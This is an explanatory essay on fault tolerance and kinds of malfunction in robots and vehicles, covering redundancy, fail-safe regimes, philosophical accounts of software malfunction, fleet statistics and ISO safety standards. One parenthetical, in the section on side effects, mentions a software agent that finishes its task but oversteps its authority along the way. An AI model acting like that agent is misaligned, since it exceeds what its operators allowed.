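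Engineers have long relied on this arithmetic. Parhami describes two computer projects that NASA sponsored in the 1970s, both with a target of one failure per billion hours during a ten-hour flight. MIT's design used three copies of the hardware with voting. Stanford's ran copies of each software task on separate off-the-shelf computers, which voted on the results.

Voting does not protect against a weakness that all the units share. If all three scanners get their power through one loose cable, they drop out together. Worse, if none of the three can detect glass, they will all report that the way is clear and outvote an ultrasonic sensor that has detected a glass door. Parhami recommends design diversity, which means building the redundant units to different designs so that they are less likely to go wrong in the same way.

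Robots in a group can use each other as backups. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) have each robot prepare a backup communication path to the group's leader before a fault occurs. The robot compares the position data from the two paths and applies a statistical test of whether the difference is more likely under a fault or under ordinary noise. If the test indicates a fault, the robot switches to the backup path, then returns to the original once the fault has cleared. Oğuz and colleagues demonstrated this in formations of 20 robots and report high detection accuracy with few false positives, though they assume that the leader has no fault.

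### Responses to failures

When a function will not recover by itself, the machine can switch to a spare, continue in a degraded mode (a planned state with reduced performance) or stop somewhere safe. Engineers have used the terms for these outcomes inconsistently. Some call a car "fail-operational" if it keeps driving normally after a fault, while others use the term for a car that keeps only enough function to pull over.

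In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2022, first published in 2021), Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues try to settle the matter by asking whether the system remains in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it performs at least as well as people expect of a fault-free system.

| Regime | Function | Performance | Safe state? | On the delivery robot |
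|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Continues | At least nominal | Yes | One scanner dies and a second covers everything the specification requires |
| Fail-degraded | Continues | Below nominal | Yes | The second scanner has a shorter range, so the robot drives at half speed |
| Fail-safe | Stops | None | Yes | The robot parks beside the wall and alerts the pharmacy |
| Fail-unsafe | May continue or stop | Any | No | The robot drives on blind, or stops across a fire exit |

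A petrol car's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly after an engine fault, is fail-degraded. Stolte and colleagues define "fail-safe" more narrowly than Avižienis and colleagues, who apply it to any system whose failures are all minor. For Stolte and colleagues, a fail-safe system has to give up its function and move to a well-defined condition.

The label depends on which part of the machine it describes. For example, a car's electronic steering may use two motors, A and B. If a fault stops motor A from turning the steering but doesn't make it block the steering, motor A is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the required force by itself, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply less than that but enough to steer safely.

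A second example is a car that drives itself, within its operating conditions, without a human driver as backup. Its normal driving software constantly prepares an emergency path to a stopping place. If that software breaks down, an independent system called Safe Halt steers the car along the path and uses its own obstacle detection to choose a speed that avoids collisions. The car is then fail-safe even though its driving software is fail-unsafe. This works only if the path was good, since Safe Halt can adjust only the speed. The component that switches between the two systems must also keep working despite the fault.

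A regime applies only to a particular combination of faults, so the claim "our robot is fail-safe" is harder to justify than it sounds. A robot with 20 possible faults can have just one of them in 20 ways, but there are more than a million possible combinations, and the claim is false if even one combination is unsafe. Car makers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is mainly theoretical, that nobody had yet validated it in series production, and that it may not be practical to divide the problems of a real, complex system into separate faults.

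None of their criteria involves duration. A three-second dropout and a dead scanner can both put the robot into the same degraded mode, and at first they probably should, because the robot can't tell them apart. In the racing car, each sensor likewise has a flag that is 1 if its signal is valid and up to date, and 0 otherwise. The car's response depends on which information is missing and what it can still do without it. Shan and colleagues have the car brake at once if it loses its inertial sensor, its wheel-speed signal, or both satellite and laser positioning. If it loses only a dedicated speed sensor, it continues at reduced speed.

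### Fault diagnosis on driverless shuttles

Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, combine many of these ideas on shuttle buses that drive in ordinary traffic in Germany with a legally required safety driver. Small diagnostic modules each monitor one thing, such as how often a laser scanner sends data, how late the map of obstacles arrives, or whether different estimates of the shuttle's position agree. Every module reports one of five states: OK, WARNING, ERROR, IGNORE or UNKNOWN. WARNING means abnormal behaviour that does not yet impair the function, and ERROR means a severe malfunction that affects safety.

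The software can also account for dependencies between parts. Localization needs sensor data, and perception needs both. In one test, the team cut off a sensor with dependencies switched off, and the sensor, localization and perception groups all ended up in ERROR. In the next test, with dependencies switched on, only the sensor group stayed in ERROR, while the other two went to IGNORE. This fault isolation spares the safety driver multiple alarms for one fault. However, a group in IGNORE could have a fault of its own, which the display would presumably hide until the sensors recovered.

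The display briefly showed the fault in the wrong part. A localization module detected the missing data before the sensor module did, because the sensor module measured message frequency over a sliding window and was slower to register the drop. The window calculation for the hospital robot caused the same delay, but here it affected the reported location of the fault as well as the time of the alarm.

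The diagnosis also depends on what the shuttle is doing. At a bus stop, the planning software sends no plans because it has no destination yet, so the framework ignores their absence. Once the shuttle is under way, the framework treats missing plans as an ERROR.

If a fault leaves the driving software unable to plan around obstacles, the shuttle brakes immediately at 1 m/s². From 18 km/h, it stops after 5 seconds and 12.5 metres. If the software can still plan, it calculates a stop that allows for obstacles. The shuttle also saves up to 30 seconds of data from before the incident.

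Orf and colleagues tested the framework in six short scenarios with faults they induced. The tests show that the logic works as its designers intended, but they do not measure how often the shuttles would raise false alarms or miss real faults in a year of service. An operator would need to know those rates before removing the safety driver.

### When the cause lasts longer than the symptom

A problem's cause and its symptom can last for different lengths of time, but the view so far treats duration as one property. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) classifies faults in vehicle perception by persistence. Permanent faults last until someone repairs or replaces the part. Transient faults are temporary and hard to reproduce, such as when electromagnetic interference flips a bit in the sensor data. Intermittent faults recur at irregular intervals, such as when a laser scanner's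 connection fails only at certain temperatures. These categories describe the fault, whereas IFAC's "failure" and "malfunction" describe what happens to the function.

| | Symptom comes and goes | Symptom lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause is temporary** | Sunlight dazzles the scanner for a second | Interference corrupts the stored map, and the robot is lost until someone reloads it |
| **Cause is permanent** | A programming mistake causes trouble only when two messages arrive together | The motor controller burns out |

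The programming mistake is hard to classify by duration. Ward staff see a malfunction, because the robot freezes now and then and recovers. But the programmer knows that the mistake has been in every copy of the software since it was written and will stay there until someone removes it. If the maintenance team takes "malfunction" to mean that the trouble will pass, they will keep restarting a robot that needs a software update.

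Such problems are also hard to detect. Suppose the robot freezes at random, once an hour on average, and a technician watches it for 20 minutes. The chance of seeing no freeze is exp(−1/3), or about 72%, so the technician may well find no fault and send the robot back to the ward. The technician would have to watch for three hours to have a 95% chance of seeing a freeze. If the robot freezes only when carrying a load over a lift threshold, the technician won't see the problem in the workshop, however long they watch.

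Some diagnostic tools depend on engineers being able to replay the problem. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists the shuttle framework alongside other diagnostic methods, including ROCAS, which looks for the cause of an accident by re-running the scenario in simulation with changed software and physical parameters. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on autonomous heavy vehicles, aims to work from the recording of the incident alone, which makes recordings like the shuttle's 30 seconds much more valuable. The same paper cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often spread across several communicating components even when the repair affected only one file.

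Other recent work automates fault diagnosis. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a software agent picks the most promising explanation of a safety violation, checks whether the suspected module's behaviour fits the evidence from the run, and repeats this until the diagnosis is specific enough or no candidates remain. *SDVDiag* (Weiß, Dettinger and Weyrich, 2025) traces faults in connected vehicles, where the cause may lie in a remote server rather than in the car.

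A malfunction is not always milder than a failure, either. Oğuz and colleagues note that robot swarms tolerate the complete failure of a robot much better than a partial one. The other robots can often manage without one that has stopped transmitting, but one that keeps moving and sending out wrong positions can mislead its neighbours, which pass the error on. Similarly, if two delivery robots share a map and one intermittently reports a blocked corridor as clear, it could mislead the other.

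Whether a loss of function counts as "permanent" can depend on how the system recovers. When the robot's software locks up, it stays that way until a nurse restarts it, so in the working sense this is a failure. If the maker adds a timer that restarts the software after it has been unresponsive for two seconds, the robot recovers by itself and the maker can report the same events as malfunctions, even though the programming mistake is still there and the software locks up just as often.

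## The view that dysfunction is a unit falling short of its type

The delivery robot that misses its charging dock in 8 of 100 attempts is hard to classify by duration. Each miss lasts under a minute before the robot tries again, but it has been missing at that rate for months. The problem is apparent only when someone compares the robot with others of the same model, and three philosophers have based a definition of dysfunction on that comparison.

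*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) uses "malfunction" as the general term for both dysfunction and misfunction. A unit dysfunctions, in the sense used so far, when it falls short of what people can justifiably expect of its type. It misfunctions when it performs its function but also has an avoidable, unwanted side effect. Neither definition includes a condition on duration, so "malfunction" here covers far more than the intermittent irregularity that control engineers mean by the word.

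### Unreliable and ineffective units

Their main example of dysfunction is a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth. It usually starts the car, but not when the gap lines up with the flywheel, the toothed wheel that the motor has to turn. It fails to start the car more often than normal starter motors do, so it is unreliable. Other functions can be performed better or worse. An old, cracked windscreen wiper still wipes but leaves streaks, so it is ineffective. The robot that misses its dock is unreliable. A robot that a worn motor limits to half speed is ineffective, though the control engineers counted this as neither a malfunction nor a failure.

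Whether a unit is dysfunctional depends on what it is able to do, so one bad result doesn't settle the question. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can miss. A missile is dysfunctional only if it cannot hit the kind of target it was designed to hit. Poor performance in an improvised use doesn't count as dysfunction either, so a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a dysfunctional doorstop.

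On this view, a unit is judged by the standard of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional as long as it hits as often as other guns of its model. Similarly, if a maker sells a ballpoint pen that barely writes on most paper, none of those pens is dysfunctional, because each writes no worse than expected for its model. Floridi and colleagues accept this, though they are reluctant to say that such a pen functions properly. They would call it badly designed, and the same goes for a robot model that cannot detect glass doors.

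This view also allows the comparison class to change. A camera from a model that never takes pictures is not dysfunctional compared with others of its model, but one may call it dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. So two people can agree on all the facts about a robot and still disagree about whether it is dysfunctional, because one compares it with others of its model and the other compares it with delivery robots in general.

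### Side effects

Products can be recalled as hazardous even though they still perform their function. Some recalled Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated when switched on and could burn the photographer. A recalled gas oven cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

For one unit, misfunction requires that

- using it produces a particular side effect,
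- the side effect gives people a reason not to use it, and
- normal units of the same type don't produce it.

For a whole type, the third condition instead requires that there be, at least in principle, a comparable type that has the same function but does not produce the side effect. The oven meets this condition because other ovens do not have this effect on the floor.

If one delivery robot squeals and the others don't, that robot misfunctions, probably because it has a dysfunctional component such as a dry bearing. If all of them squeal, the type misfunctions because of its design. Floridi and colleagues think the difference matters for product recalls, because repairing individual units doesn't fix a poor design.

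Floridi and colleagues judge whether a product malfunctions by asking whether its unwanted effect is avoidable, which requires an alternative that is about as useful and available without extraordinary effort. A car with a horrible squeal malfunctions by this test because cars don't have to squeal, whereas a petrol car's pollution is not a malfunction because burning petrol does pollute. In 2006 the philosopher of technology Franssen had proposed, roughly, that a product malfunctions if its users have a reason to avoid it. By that definition every petrol car malfunctions, since its pollution is some reason not to drive it. If the reason had to be *decisive*, the squealing car would count as working properly, since people would still drive it.

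They noticed that clean vehicles were becoming available, and that people might come to regard pollution as a misfunction. An unchanged car could therefore begin to misfunction because another company started selling a cleaner one. A robot maker that wants to know whether its robots misfunction has to look at its competitors' robots too.

### Is harmlessness part of the function?

One can object that a camera's function is to take pictures *without harming anyone*, since nobody wants a camera that burns people. On that description, the overheating camera performs its function badly, and misfunction is just a case of dysfunction.

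Floridi and colleagues reply that this makes the word "function" cover too much. If a camera's function includes not burning its user, it must also include not interfering with other appliances, distracting people with noise, giving off smoke or smelling foul. The list of harms to exclude is endless, so every statement of a function would have to end with "and so on". They prefer to define the function as the good effect the product should bring about, and to treat "without burning the photographer" as a constraint on how it does so.

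This works well against an open-ended list of harms, but less well against a single harm that somebody has written down. The delivery robot's specification includes a rule against touching anyone. The rule is short, an engineer can test it, and it is listed as a requirement alongside the 15-minute time limit. It seems a little artificial to say that the time limit is part of the robot's function and the rule against touching people isn't.

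The category is more useful for harms nobody thought of. If the robot's motor disturbs a heart monitor, no line of the specification may forbid it, so Smith would not count it as a failure, but a nurse can report a misfunction straight away. (A software agent that finishes its task but oversteps its authority on the way might fit here as well.)

### Comparing a unit with its fleet

A mechanic can see missing teeth. The docking problem is visible only in the numbers. If a healthy robot misses each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in n attempts is

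P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are the misses. With n = 100 and p = 0.01, the terms from k = 8 upwards add up to about 0.000008, or one in 120,000.

That is strong evidence against one robot, but an operator has to choose an alarm level before knowing which robot is bad. The table shows the options for runs of 100 attempts.

| Alarm level | Healthy robots flagged (1 miss in 100) | Robots caught if they really miss 3 in 100 | Robots caught if they really miss 8 in 100 |
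|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses | 1.8% | 35% | 96% |
| 6 or more misses | 0.05% | 8% | 82% |
| 8 or more misses | 0.0008% | 1% | 55% |

In a fleet of 500, the lowest alarm level would send about nine healthy robots to the workshop in every round. The highest would almost never do so, but it would fail to flag nearly half of the robots that are as bad as ours. Reliably detecting the mildly bad ones requires more data. An alarm set at 22 misses in 1,000 attempts flags about as small a share of healthy robots as the six-miss level does, and it catches about 95% of those that miss 3 in 100. At ten dockings a day, collecting that much data takes 100 days rather than 10.

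The result also depends on which robots the operator uses for comparison. The robot may be fine and its dock dirty, which the operator can check by sending a healthy robot to the same dock and seeing whether it misses as often. In a small fleet, the operator should also leave the suspect robot out when calculating the norm. If four robots each miss 1 docking in 100 and the fifth misses 8, the average of all five is 2.4. Eight misses then look like a 1-in-350 event, instead of the 1-in-120,000 event they would be at the other four robots' rate.

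The comparison fails when a whole fleet ages together. Suppose a hospital bought 50 robots in the same month, and the lenses of their docking cameras clouded at the same pace. After three years, every robot misses its dock 8 times in 100. No robot stands out as worse than the others, though one with a new lens might look unusually good.

Floridi and colleagues warn against comparing a broken dart gun only with other broken ones. Their definition allows a different standard, because what people can *justifiably* expect need not be the current average, but they leave a full analysis of that notion for later. An obvious candidate is the robot's own record from when it was new, which would reveal the clouded lenses at once. But few people would expect a three-year-old robot to dock as well as it did in its first week, so the operator also needs to know how fast a healthy robot declines. Neither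 the robot's own record nor the current average would reveal a weakness that every robot has had since it left the factory.

### The argument that software cannot dysfunction

Copies of a program are an extreme case of a shared design. Floridi and colleagues argue that because each installed copy contains the same instructions, no copy can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware running it is at fault. On this view, dysfunction requires a unit to fall short of its type, so software cannot dysfunction. What people call software malfunctions are, on the same view, typically design errors, for which only the designer is responsible.

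They give the example of a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them, so every copy adds. They argue that, strictly, one should judge a copy against the addition it was written to perform, which it performs perfectly. If the source code is right but the compiler, the program that translates it into machine instructions, garbles it, then the problem is in the compiler. The compiler is also software, so the same argument applies to it.

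A single copy of a program cannot misfunction by itself either. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the file name boot.ini, which the operating system also used for its start-up file, and several thousand computers would not start. There were no normal copies of the update to compare with the harmful ones. At most, a whole program can misfunction in comparison with another program that has the same function. A word processor would misfunction if it restarted whenever a user switched to a right-to-left language and indented the text, while a rival did not. If no rival existed, Floridi and colleagues would compare it with a possible program that met the same general specification. Even then they doubt that this is really a misfunction, because one can always trace the trouble to an error in the design or specification.

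Part of this depends on how "malfunction" is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports two other usages. For Turner, a computational system malfunctions when its behaviour departs from its specification, as when a system that is supposed to multiply adds instead. For Duncan, a machine malfunctions when it departs from its program, while a program that departs from its specification has a bug. Fresco and Primiero had earlier proposed a wider term in *Miscomputation* (2013), which counts malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts typically use the word, as only one type of miscomputation. A reply, *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), defends the view that design errors are not miscomputations if the computing mechanism is working correctly in the physical sense.

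The view's substantive claim is that the cause always lies in the design or the hardware. This matters because the cause determines who has to fix the problem. Identical copies behave differently in practice. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) separates "Bohrbugs", which produce the same error whenever the inputs and starting state are the same, from "Heisenbugs", which depend on subtle combinations of the system's state and its environment. A Heisenbug might freeze the robot on one busy ward every week and never freeze its twin upstairs. The first robot would stand out in a fleet comparison, but a technician could replace every part in it without stopping the freezes.

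Floridi and colleagues have a good answer, which is that the twin would also freeze in the same circumstances. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, fits this pattern. An operator who typed quickly could trigger a dangerous beam setting, and the blog Entropic Thoughts stresses that the fault was consistently reproducible because it was built into the design. Presumably a clinic with a slow typist could have used the same model for years without trouble. So a difference between two units running the same software is evidence of a defective unit only if both have faced similar conditions.

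### Is software self-contained?

De Haas and Houkes (2025) make the most direct challenge in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, arguing that the case against software malfunction rests on two assumptions. The first, *complete control*, is that software engineers fully determine what a machine does by writing its program. The second, *self-containedness*, is that the program is a closed unit through which they exert that control.

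They reject complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. But that limitation alone does not change the classification.

An error that nobody could have found is still an error in the design. But the point does weaken the inference from "design error" to "the engineers are to blame". De Haas and Houkes also challenge this inference, since the original argument would give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other products.

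The objection to self-containedness is more fundamental. Many people and organisations take part in creating and running a modern program, and de Haas and Houkes conclude that its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. Suppose a delivery robot's planning software relies on a map service from another company, and the service starts rounding distances to the nearest 10 cm, as its specification allows. The planning software also meets its specification, but the robot now clips door frames. If "design error" includes every combination that nobody designed, on the grounds that somebody should have designed it better, it is hard to see what could count against the claim that all software trouble is design error. De Haas (2025) adds, in a blog post of the same name, that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, or who could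 have anticipated it.

Philosophers also disagree about what a program's function is. In a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, de Haas defends an intentionalist view of software functions, in which a program's function reflects the effect its designer intended. On this view, a program that adds perfectly still fails to perform its function if its designer intended it to multiply.

### Learning, updates and calibration

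The argument of Floridi and colleagues depends on copies being the same, so it matters what happens to the copies after delivery.

A learned component need not cause difficulty for this view. If the maker trains an image-recognition network once and installs it in every robot, the copies still share one design. Randomness does not by itself make a copy dysfunctional either. Two identical software agents may give different answers to the same request, but if each succeeds 90% of the time under the same conditions, they are equally reliable. It is harder to say what a design error in a learned network would be. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code, but for a network made of millions of learned numbers, nobody has a correct version to compare with the faulty one. Engineers can criticise the training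 data or the tests, but they may be unable to identify which numbers are wrong.

If an update leaves half the fleet's robots running version 4.1 and half running 4.2, Floridi and colleagues can treat the versions as different types, since a new version may contain a different design. A robot that missed the update is then a normal example of 4.1. The ward staff will still be right to see it as doing worse than the rest, because they are judging the robot and not its software. To compare robots across the fleet, the operator has to record the version with each docking attempt, or a robot running an old version will look faulty.

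The argument is hardest to sustain when robots calibrate themselves or learn on the job. Suppose each robot adjusts its own docking offset, the correction it applies when lining up with the dock. One robot does this while the dock's marker light is broken and stores a bad offset. After someone replaces the light, the robot still misses the dock 8 times in 100, though its hardware is sound and its code is the same as the other robots'. If a technician copies the stored offset into a healthy robot, that robot starts missing too.

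Floridi and colleagues identify a program with its source code, so they could say that the offset is data and the software is fine. They could also blame the designers for letting the robot learn from a broken dock. The first reply is harder to accept the more a robot's behaviour depends on what it has learned, because the source code then determines less of where the robot goes. The second may well be right, but it explains why every robot of that model is vulnerable, not why this one is worse than its neighbours. The simplest conclusion is that the argument holds only while copies stay fixed and identical. In either case, the robot as a whole is dysfunctional, and resetting the offset will fix it.

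### Sorting malfunctions by cause

A fleet comparison flagged this robot, but the trouble began in the dock. Compagno and Borgo (2024), in *Ontological analysis of malfunctions*, offer a taxonomy for tracing such causal chains. They sort individual events by what caused them, what they cause, and whether the item could work normally at the same time. On their account, a malfunction is any event incompatible with normal function.

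| Term | Meaning | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mechanism | Process or event that is compatible with normal function but eventually causes a failure | Heat gradually damages the motor controller |
| Failure condition | State with the same role | The controller is damaged but still works |
| Failure | Malfunction event that brings about a fault | The controller burns out |
| Fault | Malfunction state with a cause inside the item | The controller cannot power the motor |
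| Down state | Malfunction state that is not a fault, because the cause lies elsewhere | The motor is sound but gets no power |
| Non-performance event | Malfunction event that is not a failure | A nurse sends the robot off and it does not start |
| Malfunction process | Malfunction that unfolds as a process | The software calculates a route from a wrong position |
| Mere symptom | Effect of a fault that causes no failure | The motor makes no hum |

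A technician can use the distinction between a fault and a down state to decide what to repair. A car headlight with a blown bulb has a fault, but one that stays dark because a rat has gnawed through the wire is only in a down state, and replacing it would waste money. Likewise, a robot that cannot dock at all while the marker light is broken is in a down state. If the offset it stored still prevents it from docking after the light is repaired, the robot has a fault of its own.

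Compagno and Borgo use the scheme to compare rival definitions. Del Frate had sorted existing definitions of failure into three groups: loss of function, loss of the ability to perform as specified, and lasting change in the material. A chemical tank with a small crack near the top violates its specification but can still carry chemicals, so it has failed under the second group of definitions but not the first. Compagno and Borgo's "failure" matches the first group. They leave out the second because it is partly about whether the maker or the user is to blame.

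They also discuss how their account differs from that of Avižienis and colleagues, in which faults cause failures rather than the reverse. They see no contradiction, because in a long causal chain each can lead to the other. They can translate an "error" into some kind of malfunction, but they cannot reproduce the distinction between an error inside a system and a failure that its users notice, because their scheme doesn't take into account who observes what. An automated theorem prover confirmed that their formal theory is consistent, so the definitions don't contradict one another, but this doesn't show whether two engineers would classify the same breakdown the same way.

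The scheme helps little with the robot that misses 8 docks in 100. Compagno and Borgo set aside partial performance and probability, and they classify individual events rather than types. They could log each missed attempt as a non-performance event, but a healthy robot's occasional miss would get the same label. The scheme has no category for the fact that one robot misses eight times as often as the others.

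## The view that a machine can be unsafe with nothing broken

The robots that drive into glass doors are hard to classify under any of the views so far. Car makers and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, hold that a machine can injure someone while every part of it does what its designers specified. Car makers have written a separate safety standard for such cases, and Leveson has built a theory of accidents around them.

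### Two standards for road vehicles

The older of the car makers' two standards, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical or electronic systems. The newer standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), repeats this definition. Malfunctioning behaviour includes any deviation from the intended function that a fault causes, whether a controller dies or a scanner drops out. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is itself safe.

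ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cases where that assumption is false. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and it recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers wrote down, such as an incomplete rule about following distance that lets a car drive too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. The delivery robot's inability to detect glass is a performance insufficiency. If nobody required the robot to detect glass, it also has an insufficiency of specification.

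The ISO definition is narrower than the working sense of the term. It requires a functional insufficiency to contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. The same scanner in a hospital without any glass would have at most a "potential" functional insufficiency. A robot design that is merely too slow would have none, unless delivering medicine late counts as a hazard.

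ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they need different measures. Engineers could check the scanner against its specification and learn nothing about glass, because the specification doesn't mention it. The two standards are otherwise closely related. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO 21448 uses the same definition with "hazardous" in place of "malfunctioning".

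### Rating the risk of a malfunction

Under ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, current edition 2018), a team imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rates it in three ways.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | – |
| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under about 1% of driving time | About 1–10% | Over about 10% |
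| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm | At least 90% | Under 90% | – |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strictly the maker must design and test against the malfunction. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, but there is a shortcut, which is to add up the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, the maker's ordinary quality management is enough. (Each rating also has a zero class, for harmless, incredible or easily controlled events.)

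A team might rate sudden full braking on a busy motorway S3, E4 and C3, which adds up to 10 and gives ASIL D. The same malfunction at walking pace in a car park might get S1, E4 and C1, which adds up to 6, too low for an ASIL.

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the part goes wrong. Controllability usually depends heavily on the driver, so its rating can change when there is no driver. If nearly every driver could correct a certain steering error, a team might rate it S3, E4 and C1, which gives level B. With nobody at the wheel, the same error might be rated C3, which would raise the level to D.

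None of this would help anyone find the problem with the glass doors, because a scanner's light would pass through glass even if the scanner fully met level D.

### Triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency, like a dormant fault, can go unnoticed for a long time. ISO calls the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car is driving on a motorway when its automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy at recognising objects, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. For the robot, the triggering condition is a closed glass door in its path.

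ISO also distinguishes what happens inside the machine from what the machine does. When the scanner reports a clear path through a closed glass door, it produces an output insufficiency. If an ultrasonic sensor detects the door, the robot stops anyway, so its behavior is not hazardous. The robot hits the door only if the ultrasonic sensor also misses it, perhaps because the door stands at an angle and reflects the sound away. The scanner's weakness is then a "multiple-point" functional insufficiency, meaning that it is dangerous only in combination with another.

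People can trigger a machine's hazardous behaviour by misusing it. When the porter took the robot out to the snowy car park, he used it in a way its maker never intended. ISO calls this direct misuse and treats it as a potential triggering condition if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it. Indirect misuse makes the consequences of hazardous behaviour harder to avoid but doesn't cause the behaviour.

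ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant that requires the driver to watch the road. One condition exposes a weakness in the car's sensing and causes the car to follow a wrong path. Another prevents the camera that monitors the driver from detecting that he isn't paying attention. No part of the car is broken, and harm occurs only if both conditions are present while the driver is inattentive.

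### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A bed blocks the corridor and the robot waits | The robot approaches a closed glass door |
| **Unknown** | The robot crosses a new kind of floor covering without trouble | A new mirrored wall makes the scanner report a corridor that isn't there |

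The mirrored wall stops being an unknown hazard once someone at the manufacturer thinks of it or a robot hits it. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers must prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter other unsafe ones. They therefore try to reduce both known and unknown hazards by identifying the unknown ones and then making the known ones safe.

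The search for triggering conditions can begin on paper. An engineer who knows that the scanner's light passes through glass can list other transparent things in a hospital, such as partition screens and display cabinets. Engineers can also start with a dangerous manoeuvre and work backwards. A study sponsored by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, applied an earlier version of the standard to lane changes and lane centring on a generic automated motorway car, and listed potential hazards and the events that might trigger them. But such lists depend on what people happen to think of. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, says that no mature method exists for finding triggering conditions systematically. Wan proposes a structured vocabulary that links scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, with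 software to support the analysis.

Simulation lets engineers vary what the search has found. If a scene has six properties, such as the door's angle, its tint and the lighting, and each can take five values, there are 15,625 combinations. One computer would need about 11 days to try them all at a minute each. Twenty-five well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, but they can miss a collision that requires three conditions at once. More seriously, a simulator contains only what someone modelled. If its glass reflects the scanner's light like a brick wall, the simulated robot will stop at every glass door.

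Tests in real buildings or on real roads can reveal conditions nobody modelled, but rare ones take many trips to appear. Suppose 1,000 different conditions can each make the robot hit something, and each occurs on one trip in 100,000. Together they cause a collision on about one trip in 100. In 10,000 test trips, the robot would have about 100 collisions, which would reveal about 95 of the conditions. If the engineers fixed all 95, the collision rate would fall only from 1% to about 0.9%. If a single condition had caused all the collisions, the engineers would probably have found it within a few hundred trips, and one repair would have prevented them all.

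Engineers can make a known hazard safe by changing the machine or by restricting its use. The robot's maker could add an ultrasonic sensor or keep the robot out of corridors with glass doors. The restriction costs less but makes the robot less useful. ISO also lists handing control to a person and taking steps against foreseeable misuse.

Developers decide when the remaining risk is low enough by setting an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. They also set a validation target, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour. The 2022 edition added a chapter on monitoring vehicles after their release. This matters because the surroundings can change. For example, a hospital that has no glass doors may install some later.

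### Machine learning under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 already covers insufficiencies in AI algorithms. In December 2024 ISO added a specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which deals with output insufficiencies as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. It therefore covers both sides of the division between the two older standards, since a network can recognise objects badly because of its training, a bug in the software around it or a damaged chip.

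The document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing argument for safety. ISO notes that the document concentrates on machine learning. An August 2024 ISO draft lists sections on metrics and thresholds, architecture, and data.

The hospital robot can illustrate why a trained component needs these measures, though it isn't a road vehicle. Suppose its maker adds a camera and trains a network to recognise glass doors. No programmer has written a rule for what a glass door looks like, so the maker has none to inspect. The maker can instead require the network to detect at least 99.5% of closed glass doors from three metres away, in stated lighting, and test it on pictures from hospitals that supplied no training data. If only 12 of 40,000 training pictures show a glass door, the remedy is probably more pictures of glass doors. An architectural remedy would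 be to add an ultrasonic sensor that can stop the robot whatever the network reports.

All these definitions may change. In October 2025, ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision, and in February 2026 it did the same for ISO/PAS 8800. The comment period on a working draft of the next ISO 26262 vocabulary closed in March 2026.

### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson's theory is more general than the car standards and covers people and organisations as well as machines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with the usual way of analysing a complicated machine, which is to divide it into parts, study each one and combine the results. This works for weight, because an aircraft weighs as much as all its parts added together. It works for safety only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone and don't affect each other through feedback or other indirect routes.

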